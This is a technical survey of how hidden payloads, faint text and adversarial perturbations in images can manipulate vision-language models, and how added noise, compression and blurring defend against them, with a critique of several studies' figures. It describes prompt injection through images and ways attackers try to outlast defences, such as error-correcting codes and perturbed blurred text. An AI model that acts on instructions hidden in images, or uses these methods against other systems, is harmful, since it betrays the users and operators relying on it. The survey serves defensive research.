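# Noise-based defences against steganographic manipulation of vision-language models

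## How a vision-language model reads an image and what can be hidden in one

Noise-based defences against steganographic manipulation protect vision-language models (VLMs) from changes to images that people do not notice. VLMs take images and text as input and answer in text. A person may ask one what is in a photograph, and a company may use one to sort uploaded documents or operate a website from screenshots. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in something ordinary so that onlookers do not suspect it is there. An attacker can hide a message in a picture, or make other small changes to its pixels, to try to alter what a VLM does with it.

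A hidden modification is any unnoticed change that someone makes to an image in order to affect a model. Such changes tend to depend on small, exact differences between pixel values, while the visible content of the image mostly does not. A defender can therefore add random values to the image, take the majority answer over several noisy copies, rebuild the image without its finest detail, or train the model to ignore that detail. Whether these defences work depends on the kind of modification and where in the processing it takes effect.

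### From pixels to the language model

Most current VLMs consist of a vision encoder, which turns square patches of an image into vectors (lists of numbers), a connector, which converts those vectors into the format of a language model, and the language model itself. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write this as a composition of functions. With the preparation of the image added as a step of its own, it becomes

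answer = L( C( E( P(x) ) ), t )

where x is the image, P the preparation, E the vision encoder, C the connector, t the text that accompanies the image and L the language model.

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many experiments on defences use. Its preparation step pads an image to a square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). A phone photograph of 4,032 × 3,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, therefore shrinks twelvefold in each direction, and every value in the small version is a weighted average of at least 144 original values. If someone moves each original value up or down by one level at random, these changes largely cancel in the average, leaving a typical change of about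 a twelfth of a level. Rounding to whole levels then restores most values to what they would have been without the changes. But a uniform change across a wide area survives the resizing intact.

The software then normalises each value by dividing it by 255, subtracting a fixed mean and dividing by a fixed spread. OpenCLIP, an open implementation of the image-and-text model CLIP, uses a mean of about 0.481 and a spread of about 0.269 for red, so a change of one level in a red value becomes a change of about 0.015. This step loses no information, because anyone can reverse the arithmetic.

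The vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5 comes from CLIP. It cuts the small image into a grid of 24 × 24 patches, each 14 pixels on a side. As the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains, an encoder of this type flattens each patch into a list of values and multiplies it by a learned matrix to obtain a first vector. In LLaVA-1.5, this step turns 588 pixel values into 1,024 numbers. Because the vector holds more numbers than the patch, the step need not destroy even the faintest detail. The encoder's later layers then mix the vectors through self-attention, in which each patch's vector draws on all the others. These layers weaken some tiny changes and amplify others, depending on how the encoder was trained. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, a task that rarely depends on the last digit of a pixel value, but this training does not guarantee that the encoder ignores that digit.

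LLaVA's connector, a two-layer network, finally expands each of the 576 vectors from 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, and the language model processes them together with the words of the question. Larger vectors do not always preserve the information in a usable form. Li and colleagues listed each image's nearest neighbours among the encoder's outputs and again after the connector. The two lists agreed on at most 61.6% of entries in LLaVA and little more than a tenth in Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba. Low agreement is a doubtful measure of information loss, because Qwen2.5-VL's vectors were better after the connector than before it for finding other pictures of the same bird species, with a success rate among the top five results of 26.4% against 11.7%. The connector had rearranged the information, and the rearrangement alone does not show whether a faint signal survived.

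Other models shorten the list of vectors before the language model receives it. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides the figures below for Gemma 3, Google's open model, and *VTCBench* (2025) provides those for Qwen3-VL.

| Model | Image size | Patch vectors | Vectors passed on | Method of reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 × 336 | 576 | 576 | none |
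| InternVL3.5, single view | 448 × 448 | 1,024 | 256 | packs each 2 × 2 block into one vector |
| Gemma 3 | 896 × 896 | 4,096 | 256 | averages each 4 × 4 block |
| Qwen3-VL | 896 × 896 (example) | 3,136 | 784 | a small network merges each 2 × 2 block |

Gemma 3 averages sixteen vectors into one, which discards the differences among them, whereas packing only reorders the numbers. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Qwen3-VL also takes vectors from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. A defence that cleaned only the encoder's final output would leave any manipulation in those intermediate vectors untouched.

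Resizing is thus the step that most reliably removes fine detail, and newer models do less of it. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, name two common ways of keeping detail in large images: varying the number of patches with the size of the picture, and cutting the picture into tiles that the encoder processes separately. Commercial services also keep more detail than they used to. Under OpenAI's published rules for developers, the older GPT-4o receives the phone photograph at 1,024 × 768 pixels, while GPT-6 Astra by default receives all 4,032 × 3,024. The formula in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives about 1,269 × 952 for older Claude models and about 2,212 × 1,659 for version 4.7 and later. Pictures already within the limits keep their size. Resizing is therefore less likely to destroy something hidden in individual pixels today than in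 2023, and LLaVA-1.5 may appear safe in an experiment with large originals partly because of resizing that a current model would not perform.

OpenAI and Anthropic (the latter in *Vision*) both state that their models receive no metadata, the descriptive text that an image file can carry alongside its pixels. A modification to an image can therefore reach these models only if it is in the pixels.

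### Writing a payload into the pixels

In steganography, an embedding scheme hides a message (the payload) in an original picture (the cover image) to produce a stego image. Schemes fall into a few families that differ in how fragile their payloads are.

The oldest family of methods hides the message in the least significant bits (LSB) of the pixel values. A computer stores each value as eight binary digits, and changing the last one shifts the value by one level out of 255. An LSB scheme overwrites that digit with one bit of the message, which changes about half of the values it touches, each by one level. Even the 336 × 336 image has room for about 42,000 bytes at one bit per value. More careful versions place the bits in textured regions or along edges, where people are less likely to notice the changes. Pathade (2025), in *Invisible Injections*, notes that compression or a change of file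 format easily ruins a message hidden this way.

Frequency schemes first apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which expresses each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to fine stripes. The strength of each pattern is called a coefficient, and the scheme writes the payload into selected coefficients. Designers favour patterns in the middle of the range because changes to the coarse ones would be visible and JPEG compression tends to discard the finest ones. Changing one coefficient affects the whole block, so a change of eight units alters the 64 pixels by about one level on average (as a root mean square). A payload hidden this way is more likely to survive compression than one hidden with LSB.

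Learned methods train two neural networks together, an encoder that writes the payload into the image and a decoder that reads it back. This encoder is unrelated to a VLM's vision encoder. They are trained to keep the stego image close to the cover and to recover the message. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the HiDDeN scheme also inserts simulated distortions between the two networks during training, so that they learn to hide messages in a way that withstands such distortions. Added noise is itself a distortion, so schemes of this type pose an obvious difficulty for noise-based defences. Other learned methods use invertible networks, which hide the message by running a computation forwards and recover it by running the same computation backwards. Still others generate a new picture to carry the message.

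Researchers usually express the visible cost of embedding as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( 255² / MSE )

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the pixel values of the two images. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. If every value changes by exactly one level, the MSE is 1 and the PSNR is about 48 dB. Filling every least significant bit with random payload changes half the values and gives a PSNR of about 51 dB.

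Pathade counts a stego image as acceptable if its PSNR is above 35 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of 4.5 levels, and if it meets conditions on two other similarity scores. PSNR averages over the whole picture, so an image can pass this threshold despite a large local change. Raising a single 14 × 14 patch of the LLaVA-sized image by 100 levels leaves an obvious square, but the image still scores 35.7 dB. Tests with people are a better check. In Pathade's study, 150 participants compared originals with stego images and judged correctly 54.2% of the time. Pathade calls this indistinguishable from guessing, but the reported confidence interval, 51.4% to 57.0%, excludes 50%, so the changes were hard to see and perhaps not quite invisible.

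A stego image may look faithful to the original but carry an unreadable message. Sun and colleagues hid written instructions in photographs with five learned schemes and counted how often the decoder returned the text without error. On one set of photographs, SteganoGAN reached 40.2 dB and 79% exact recovery, while CLPSTNet reached 41.6 dB and 98%. HiDDeN, at 33.0 dB, never recovered a complete text, probably because its design suits much shorter messages.

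### Perturbations and triggers

An adversarial perturbation contains no message. It is a small change to pixel values that an attacker computes so as to alter a particular model's output. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, give the standard definition. If F is the model, x the image, y the correct answer and δ the perturbation, an untargeted attack looks for the δ that

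maximises Loss( F(x + δ), y ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where the loss measures how far the model's output lies from y. A targeted attack instead minimises the distance to an answer of the attacker's choosing. The limit ε is the budget. Most work on images applies it to the largest change in any single value, so a budget of 8/255 allows a value of 120 to end anywhere from 112 to 128. A perturbation that uses this budget in full at every pixel has a PSNR of about 30 dB, well below Pathade's threshold for hidden payloads. Papers on perturbations and papers on steganography often mean different things by "imperceptible".

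Computing δ directly requires the model's internal parameters. Attackers without them query the model repeatedly, or compute the perturbation on a similar model and hope that it also works on the target. Jain and colleagues attribute such weaknesses partly to the vision encoder, which developers reuse from earlier image models and whose susceptibility to perturbations the VLM inherits.

A backdoor trigger works only if the attacker has already tampered with the model, typically by adding manipulated examples to its training data, so that it responds in a chosen way to a chosen pattern. The attacker can then place the pattern in any image. The model behaves normally on images without the pattern, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor.

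### Three routes to the model's behaviour

What a defence must do depends more on how a modification affects the model's behaviour than on what the modification is called. The formula for a VLM distinguishes the different ways this can happen.

On the **steering route**, the attacker changes x so that the unaltered vision encoder produces different vectors. Adversarial perturbations work this way. The defence must bring those vectors close to the ones the original image would have produced, either by disrupting the perturbation before the encoder processes it or by making the encoder less sensitive to it. It does not have to remove every trace of the perturbation from the pixels.

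Pathade hypothesises that payloads can also steer the model, with vision encoders extracting hidden text during normal processing. It is unclear how they would do this. An encoder trained on pictures and captions has not been trained to read LSB or DCT schemes, and Pathade's own LSB method scatters the bits according to a secret key that the model does not have. The payload could equally change an answer by acting as a crude perturbation, whatever its wording. Evidence for the hypothesis would have to show that the model follows the particular instruction hidden in the image.

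On the **decoding route**, the attacker alters t, the text the language model receives. A program extracts the payload from the image and passes the resulting words to the model. This can happen when an AI agent is able to run code on an uploaded file. Sun and colleagues include this possibility among their threats and cite an earlier attack in which a model recovered harmful requests from innocuous images and carried them out. The vision encoder need not be involved. The defence must damage the payload beyond repair in the file that the program opens. Noise or resizing that a VLM applies during its own preparation of the image comes too late.

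A hidden message that must be decoded exactly is easy for a defender to disrupt. A 100-character sentence takes 800 bits. If a defence flips each bit with a probability of 0.1%, the sentence arrives intact about 45% of the time; at 1% it almost never does. Attackers respond with error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits so that the decoder can repair a limited number of errors. The earlier attack that Sun and colleagues cite used one. The defence then has to flip more bits than the code can repair. The attacker also needs the system to run a program that can decode the scheme, and many uses of VLMs don't involve one.

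On the **trigger route**, the attacker has replaced E with a tampered encoder. The defence must keep that encoder from recognising the pattern or remove the encoder's learned response to it. Small amounts of noise may do little, because an attacker who controls training can choose a pattern broad enough to survive the noise or train the encoder to respond to noisy versions too.

A defence that blocks one route therefore may not block the others. Randomising every least significant bit destroys a simple LSB payload, but it changes each pixel value by at most one level, so it barely affects a perturbation with a budget of 8/255. Conversely, an encoder trained to withstand perturbations does not stop a separate program from reading a payload in the file.

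### Scoring attacks and defences

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. This rate depends on what counts as success. Pathade distinguishes three levels: a subtle influence that only careful analysis reveals, a clear change in behaviour, and full compliance with the hidden instruction. Pathade detects these using keyword matching and similarity of meaning. Both methods can also count accidental matches, so an ASR needs a comparison with the same questions asked about unmodified images. A defence is also measured by clean performance, the model's score on unmodified images. A low ASR alone doesn't show that a defence is useful, because replacing every image with a grey rectangle would also stop all hidden modifications.

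Both scores also depend on what the attacker knows. A defence-oblivious attack ignores the defence, whereas an adaptive attack is optimised against it. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker between these two, who controls the embedding completely and may rehearse against common resizing and compression, but does not necessarily know which detector the defender runs. An adaptive attacker can always use the oblivious attack, so a defender should expect adaptive attacks to achieve at least the ASR measured in an oblivious test.

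## Evidence that hidden payloads change what a model does

Most of the direct evidence that VLMs act on hidden messages comes from one experiment, published by Pathade in July 2025. Pathade reported that hidden instructions changed the models' behaviour in 24.3% of attempts. A defender needs to know whether the models read the hidden text or the payload merely disturbed their vision encoders, because the two require different defences. Other researchers have tested faint text and computed perturbations, with clearer results. All of this work used models that nobody had tampered with, so it covers the steering and decoding routes but not the trigger route.

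### Pathade's experiment

Pathade tested three commercial models (GPT-4V, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro Vision) and five open ones (LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4), all from 2023 or 2024. The hidden text came from 200 short prompts. A fifth were harmless controls, and the rest were meant to extract information, change the model's behaviour, manipulate its output or bypass its safety rules. The adaptive LSB scheme overwrote up to three of a value's lowest bits where the picture was busy. A combined method split each prompt into three parts, hid one part with each family of schemes and blended the results.

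| Method | ASR |
|---|---|
| Learned scheme | 31.8% |
| All three families combined | 24.3% |
| DCT scheme | 22.7% |
| Visible adversarial patch | 19.7% |
| Adaptive LSB scheme | 18.9% |
| Text written visibly on the image | 8.2% |
| Simple LSB scheme | 6.3% |

The attack worked less often on commercial models (14.8% to 18.3%) than on open ones (28.4% to 36.8%). The attack success rate fell from 31.2% for prompts of five to ten tokens (words or parts of words) to 9.4% for prompts of 26 to 30 tokens. The scoring counted 2.1% of the harmless controls as successes.

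Pathade claims synergy for the combined method, but it did worse than the learned scheme alone, and its 24.3% is almost exactly the average of the three families (24.5%). Blending would also damage the LSB part of the message. The final picture is a weighted average of three stego images, and for photographs the LSB version has a weight of 0.45, so a change of one level shrinks to 0.45 of a level. Rounding then removes it, unless the other two images also differ from the original at that pixel, in which case the last bit is more or less arbitrary.

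The average over models is also hard to reproduce. Pathade reports rates for seven of the eight models, and these average 25.8%. If all models are weighted equally, the overall figure of 24.3% implies an ASR of about 14% for the eighth, the smaller LLaVA-1.5, whereas the larger version scored 34.7%. The abstract also mentions twelve datasets, but the methods section lists six.

Some of Pathade's statistics are also inconsistent with each other. The confidence intervals are consistent with about 500 attempts per family. With that many, the three success rates give an F statistic (variation between groups relative to variation within them) of about 12, but Pathade reports 87. Even with an F of 12, the differences between families would be too large to attribute to chance. For the test with human viewers, Pathade reports an 8.9% probability that guessing alone would produce such a result, but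 the reported confidence interval implies about 0.3%.

The low score for visible text is harder to explain than any of these slips. A model that can extract an instruction from the lowest bits of an image should follow the same instruction at least as often when it appears in plain letters. Two other experiments suggest that the models Pathade found most vulnerable barely follow written instructions in images. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, Zhu (2025) wrote an instruction across a photograph of a tiger, telling the model to say hello instead of describing the picture. Models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, including MiniGPT and several versions of LLaVA, could report the text but did not obey it. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP failed to recognise even black words on a white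 background. Pathade's three highest rates, 31.2% to 36.8%, were for these models or closely related ones.

### Could an encoder read the last bit of a pixel?

To read an LSB message, a vision encoder would have to tell whether each pixel value is odd or even. The encoder's first step multiplies the values by learned weights and adds them up, so its result for 121 always lies between its results for 120 and 122, even though 121 is odd and the other two are even. Later layers could in principle learn to separate odd from even, but no caption depends on the difference. The encoder would then have to restore the order of the bits, which Pathade's scheme scrambles with a secret key, and translate each group of eight into a letter. In most cases, resizing would have mixed each value with its neighbours before the encoder received the image.

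According to Pathade, altered patches change the encoder's attention and therefore the vectors that reach the language model. This explains how a payload might disturb an answer, but not why the disturbance would match the meaning of the hidden sentence.

Two more of Pathade's results suggest disturbance. The LSB attack still succeeded 11.2% of the time after three rounds of compression, noise and scaling, although compression alone normally ruins an LSB message. Attacks built for one model also did much worse on others, succeeding 8.7% to 16.4% of the time. In addition, Pathade trained the learned scheme, the most successful one, against the target models' internal features, which amounts to computing an adversarial perturbation.

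A simple control would test whether the model reads the hidden instruction or is only disturbed by the changes to the image. It would use the same scheme to hide the instruction in one copy of an image and an equal number of random bits in another. If the model reads the payload, only the first copy should produce the instructed behaviour. Pathade's harmless prompts cannot replace this control because they don't show how often a meaningless payload would be scored as a success.

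Failure First (2026), a project that tests AI systems for failures, gave current models images with LSB payloads, and none decoded the payload from the image alone. The project does not name the models or say how many images it used, so this is weak evidence. No known study has repeated Pathade's full experiment on 2026 models.

The one contrary result comes from *Implicit Jailbreak Attacks via Cross-Modal Information Concealment on Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reports success rates above 90% on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro when the accompanying text asks the model to decode an LSB message. If the model ran a program to decode the message, the attack took the decoding route. If it did not, testing whether the wording of the request alone produced the response would require a comparison using the same request with an unmodified image.

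### Payloads with nothing to say

A payload can make a vision model less accurate even if it contains no instruction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Vision Models Against Steganographic Perturbations* (Shukri, Qutub and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models classified images with data embedded by LSB, DCT and learned schemes, keeping the PSNR above 40 dB. The LSB payload was a random string of bits. Accuracy fell from 86% to 84% for CLIP and from 87% to 85% for ViT, both of which work on patches. It fell further for two convolutional networks, which rely on small local filters, dropping from 88% to 84% for EfficientNet and from 85% to 78% for ResNet. Images near a decision boundary were affected most. ResNet's confidence in one correctly classified bird dropped from 55% to 30%, while images it had classified with 99% confidence tended to remain correctly classified.

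This supports a weak form of the steering route, in which a payload makes some answers wrong without pushing them towards any particular one. But the study has serious faults. Its conclusion reports no loss of accuracy for CLIP and EfficientNet, which contradicts its results. One passage describes the models as used with their original training, while another describes 50 further rounds of training on the task. The descriptions of the images also conflict. If the researchers embedded the data in 32 × 32 pixel images and then enlarged them to 224 × 224, each altered pixel grew to about 7 × 7. If they instead shrank large photographs after embedding the data, the alterations shrank too. CLIP's loss may also amount to only about ten images, if half of the 1,000 samples carried a payload.

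Even taken at face value, a loss of two percentage points is far too small to explain Pathade's success rates of around a third on open models. Lenient scoring might explain more of the reported successes, because Pathade's lowest level of success requires only a subtle influence on the answer, and a VLM's free-form answers can vary between runs on the same image.

### What Pathade's defences achieved

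Pathade also put the stego images through common filters. Median filtering, which replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, reduced the ASR from 24.3% to 16.8%. Gaussian smoothing reduced it to 14.2% and strong JPEG recompression to 11.7%. In a separate test, 58.2% of previously successful attacks still worked after Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 was added, which implies an ASR of about 14%. If the payloads acted as perturbations, these figures measure how well each method weakens a perturbation and are only weak evidence of whether it destroys hidden text.

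Pathade proposes a defence with four layers: mild preprocessing, which stopped 23.7% of attacks, statistical tests for hidden data (18.9%), a neural detector (32.1%), and monitoring of the model's answers (28.4%). The preprocessing layer combines smoothing, recompression and noise, but it was less effective than any of the three alone (31% to 52%), presumably because its settings are gentler. Its noise has a standard deviation of only 0.3. If the unit is one pixel level, the noise leaves about nine in ten values unchanged after rounding.

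Pathade puts the combined effect at 73.4% and describes the layers as subadditive, meaning that they achieve less together than their separate effects would suggest. If the layers worked independently, they would stop

1 − (0.763 × 0.811 × 0.679 × 0.716) = 69.9%

of attacks. Layers that partly catch the same attacks should stop fewer than that, not more. The discrepancy seems to come from an "interaction factor" of 0.85. Pathade's formula multiplies the attacks that get through by this factor, which improves the defence and gives 74.4%. Multiplying the attacks that the layers stop would give 59.4%. Neither calculation yields 73.4%.

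The individual layers raise false alarms on between 2.1% and 7.8% of legitimate images, but the combined rate is higher. If these errors are independent, about one in six legitimate images triggers at least one layer. Pathade also reports that the defence lowers accuracy on ordinary tasks by 1.4% and adds 28 milliseconds of processing time per image.

### Text that a model can read and a person overlooks

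The evidence is much stronger for hidden text that keeps the shapes of its letters. Zhu asked LLaVA-Next-72B, a large open model, to pick the breed of a cat or dog from four options, while faint text in the image told it to name a particular wrong breed. The model gave that answer for up to 37.6% of 500 images at a budget of 8/255, 65.4% at 16/255 and 76.6% at 32/255. Without an attack, it was wrong 9% of the time, so it would have named any particular wrong breed in only about 3% of cases. The model must have read the hidden text, because it gave the answer the text named. Perturbations that Zhu computed on a smaller model were far less effective, producing the target answer for at most 12.6% of images.

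Faint text works by steering the model, but unlike an LSB payload, it is something the encoder has learned to recognise. This also fits Zhu's results across models, where only the largest obeyed written instructions. Pathade found the reverse, with the highest rates on small open models.

Clusmann and colleagues (2025) tried a similar attack in medicine. According to Pathade, they added hard-to-notice text to medical images and ran 594 attacks on GPT-4o, Reka Core, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four models were susceptible. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) compared three ways of colouring near-invisible text, and the most successful was a clean overlay in a single low-contrast colour.

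Letter shapes are hard to disrupt with noise. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, a paper from the network company Cisco, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) turned 1,000 harmful prompts into pictures of black text on white and asked four models to follow the prompts. They then degraded the pictures in various ways.

| Model | ASR, unchanged picture | With Gaussian noise | With heavy blur |
|---|---|---|---|
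| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | 16.6% | 0.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.5% | 74.4% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 43.4% | 41.8% | 25.2% |

The effect of noise is within the variation between runs. When the same models received undegraded text of the same size in another part of the study, their rates differed from those in the table by 0.7 to 4.8 percentage points. Heavy blur made a real difference, but it would also make ordinary documents unreadable. However, these letters had the greatest possible contrast, and noise that leaves black text legible might still obscure text that differs from its background by 8 levels.

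Cisco's follow-up blog post, *Reading Between the Pixels*, describes an attempt to make degraded text work as an attack again. The researchers added a perturbation of up to 12.5% of the pixel range, about 32/255, to images of tiny, rotated or heavily blurred text. They computed it on four open models to move the image's vector closer to that of the written prompt. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on heavily blurred text, and from 0% to 16% for GPT-4o on rotated text. People still could not read the blurred text.

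Each rate comes from only 50 prompts, which the researchers chose because the degraded pictures had failed on both models, so the starting rate was zero by design. This selection cannot explain the result for blurred text, because Claude had followed only 0.7% of such pictures in the larger study. For rotated text, the earlier rates were 4.8% for GPT-4o and 9.2% for Claude, so some of the gain may come from prompts that would have succeeded on a second try anyway.

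A model that could read an instruction did not necessarily follow it. With the smallest text, the perturbation reduced GPT-4o's failures to read the prompt from 35 to 10, but refusals rose from 10 to 28 and only one attack succeeded. Because the researchers added the perturbation after the blur, their result does not show that an attacker could get past a defender who blurs every incoming image.

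### Perturbations that work like instructions

Zhang and colleagues manipulated models without putting text in the image. They wrote questions about a picture together with answers that had a chosen slant, such as a positive tone or an advertisement, and computed a perturbation that steered a model towards such answers. With a perturbation budget of 32/255, MiniGPT-4 included the advertisement in 51% of its answers, InstructBLIP in 49% and LLaVA in 33%. None did so for the original images. The perturbations sometimes worked better than an explicit request. LLaVA answered in Spanish 21% of the time under attack but only 1% of the time when the user asked for Spanish in the prompt.

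A hidden modification can therefore steer a model towards a specific behaviour without the model decoding a hidden message, but this requires access to a suitable model and a fairly large change to the image. A perturbation that used the whole budget at every pixel would give a PSNR of about 18 dB, far below the values Pathade reports for hidden payloads. Halving the budget reduced the share of positive answers on MiniGPT-4 from 44% to 26%, compared with 18% for the original images. Perturbations computed on MiniGPT-4 also worked on several other open models, but they did not noticeably increase the share of positive or negative answers on GPT-4o.

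The same study compared three defences on MiniGPT-4. One, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then rebuilds it with an image-generating model.

| Image | Positive answers under the "positive" attack | Negative answers under the "negative" attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no attack | 18% | 16% |
| Perturbed, no defence | 44% | 33% |
| Perturbed, then JPEG | 23% | 10% |
| Perturbed, then DiffPure | 23% | 11% |
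| Perturbed, then Gaussian noise | 66% | 32% |

Zhang and colleagues write that all three defences blocked the attack, but their figures support this only for JPEG and DiffPure. Gaussian noise had almost no effect on the negative attack, and positive answers were more common with the noise than with no defence.

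## What added noise does to a hidden signal

Gaussian noise did not stop the perturbations that Zhang and colleagues computed, although JPEG compression did. Random noise easily destroys a message that depends on exact pixel values, but it does much less to a perturbation that moves thousands of pixels in coordinated directions, because the random changes largely cancel out while the coordinated ones add up. Noise several times stronger than the perturbation can restore the correct answer in many cases, but it is plainly visible and makes the model less accurate on unmodified images.

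### A message in the lowest bit

Suppose a defender adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ pixel levels to every value of a stego image and rounds the results to whole levels. A value of 120 becomes 120 plus the whole number nearest to the noise, so its lowest bit flips whenever that number is odd. The probability of a flip is approximately

P(flip) ≈ ½ · ( 1 − (4/π) · e^(−π²σ²/2) )

The formula leaves out terms that matter only for very weak noise. At σ = 0.3 it gives 9.2%, while the exact figure is 9.6%.

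An attacker can repair some flipped bits with an error-correcting code, but information theory limits what any such code can achieve. If the noise flips each bit independently with probability p, each pixel value can carry at most

C = 1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits of the message. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for vision encoders, has 150,528 values, and a phone photograph of 4,032 × 3,024 pixels has about 36.6 million. Multiplying C by these numbers gives the largest message that can get through.

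| Noise σ (pixel levels) | Lowest bits flipped | Limit for the small image (bits) | Limit for the photograph (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.6% | 82,000 | 20 million |
| 0.5 | 31% | 15,000 | 3.7 million |
| 0.7 | 44% | 1,400 | 340,000 |
| 1.0 | 49.5% | 9 | 2,200 |
| 1.2 | 49.95% | less than 1 | 29 |

A 100-character sentence takes 800 bits, which fit easily into the small image at σ = 0.5 but no longer fit above about σ = 0.74. Very weak noise is therefore nearly useless against an attacker with a good code. The noise in Pathade's preprocessing layer (σ = 0.3) would leave room for about 10,000 characters if its unit is one pixel level. At σ = 1, the small image can carry only one character, and the PSNR is about 48 dB, so nobody would notice the noise.

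Large images need slightly more noise. At σ = 1 the photograph could still carry about 275 characters, enough for most of the prompts researchers have tried to hide. At σ = 1.5 it could carry less than one bit. These figures overstate what an attacker could hide in practice, because real codes carry less than the theoretical limit and the attacker has to choose a code without knowing how much noise the defender will add.

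An attacker can regain capacity by hiding the message in higher bits. Noise with σ = 1 flips the second-lowest bit only about 37% of the time, which leaves room for about 7,500 bits in the small image. However, using higher bits changes the picture more, which makes the changes easier to see and detect.

Frequency schemes withstand more noise without larger changes to the pixels, because they spread each bit over the 64 values of a block. In a scheme that moves a coefficient by up to eight units to write a bit, the decoder misreads the bit only if noise moves the coefficient by more than four. Pixel noise with σ = 1 moves it by about one unit, so the decoder misreads far fewer than one bit in a thousand. With one bit per block in each colour channel, the small image still carries about 2,350 bits, or nearly 300 characters, compared with 9 bits for the lowest-bit scheme. To prevent a 100-character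 sentence from fitting, the defender needs a σ of about 3, which is four times as much noise as for the lowest bit but still hard to see, at a PSNR of about 38 dB.

### Perturbations that use every pixel

An adversarial perturbation takes this spreading to its extreme, because every value in the image contributes to a single outcome. The simplest model of how this works is a linear score that is positive if the model answers "cat" and negative if it answers "dog":

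s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here x₁ to x_d are the pixel values, w₁ to w_d the weights that the model gives them and b a constant. An attacker with a budget of ε moves every value by ε in whichever direction lowers the score. All these contributions have the same sign, so the score falls by

ε · ( |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d| ) = ε‖w‖₁

Noise with a standard deviation of σ moves the values up and down at random. Its contributions partly cancel, and the score typically changes by

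σ · √( w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d² ) = σ‖w‖₂

If the noise's standard deviation σ equals the perturbation's budget ε, the perturbation moves the score ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂ times as far as the noise typically does, where w is the vector of the score's weights on the pixel values. This ratio is 1 if the score depends on a single pixel value and √d if it depends equally on all d of them. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves that for randomly chosen weights the ratio approaches √(2/π) · √d, or about 0.8√d. For the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image, this is about 310. To move the score as far as a perturbation with a budget of 8/255, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 2,500 levels, roughly ten times the full range of a pixel value.

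Even noise that strong would not undo the attack on a linear model. It is as likely to push the score further in the attacker's direction as to push it back, so it corrects fewer than half of the images that the perturbation has moved across the boundary, and accuracy on those images stays below 50%. The same limit holds for a linear model with many classes, since the correct class's score would have to rise above that of the leading class.

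The same arithmetic explains why clean images tolerate noise so well. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example with 2,500 pixel values in which random noise has to be at least 15 times as large as an adversarial perturbation to change the answer. Franceschi and colleagues extended the theory from linear classifiers to those whose decision boundary is nearly flat around an image. In their experiments, the theory accurately predicted how much noise changed the answers of VGG-19, a deep image classifier. Most photographs kept their label even when the researchers stored each value with three bits instead of eight.

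Attackers can benefit from this imbalance without full control of the image. According to *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), if an attacker can use only a random 1% of the directions in which an image can change, the smallest perturbation that works is about ten times as large as it would be with every direction available. In an image with many pixels, that may still be too small to notice, so discarding most of the image's fine detail does not guarantee safety.

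Franceschi and colleagues measured how easily noise pushes a clean image across a decision boundary. A defender wants noise to push an attacked image back, and how easily it does so also depends on the shape of the region the attack moved the image into.

### Weak noise barely helps

An early test on a VLM fits the linear prediction. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Visual Perception*, computed perturbations with a budget of 8/255 that pushed the vision encoder's vectors as far as possible from their original values. Given the perturbed images, several VLMs wrote captions that had little to do with the picture. LLaVA, for example, described a group of monkeys in a tree as a person holding a cup.

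The researchers tested a simple defence by adding Gaussian noise to the images before giving them to BLIP-2, a 2023 model. They scored its captions with CLIP, which measures how well text fits an image.

| Noise | CLIP score, clean images | CLIP score, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30.4 | 20.3 |
| 4/255 | 30.4 | 20.5 |
| 6/255 | 30.2 | 21.1 |
| 8/255 | 30.3 | 22.7 |

Noise as large as the attack's budget recovered less than a quarter of the loss. It also did almost no harm to clean images, as the theory predicts. But most of the improvement came between 5/255 and 8/255, the highest level tested, so stronger noise might have worked.

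Weak noise fails partly because attacked images can be unusually stable. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, added random noise to images and measured how far CLIP's vector for each image moved, relative to the vector's length. With noise of 1/255 or 4/255, the vectors of attacked images moved less than those of clean ones, which the researchers call false stability. The vectors of attacked images began to move disproportionately only when the noise was stronger.

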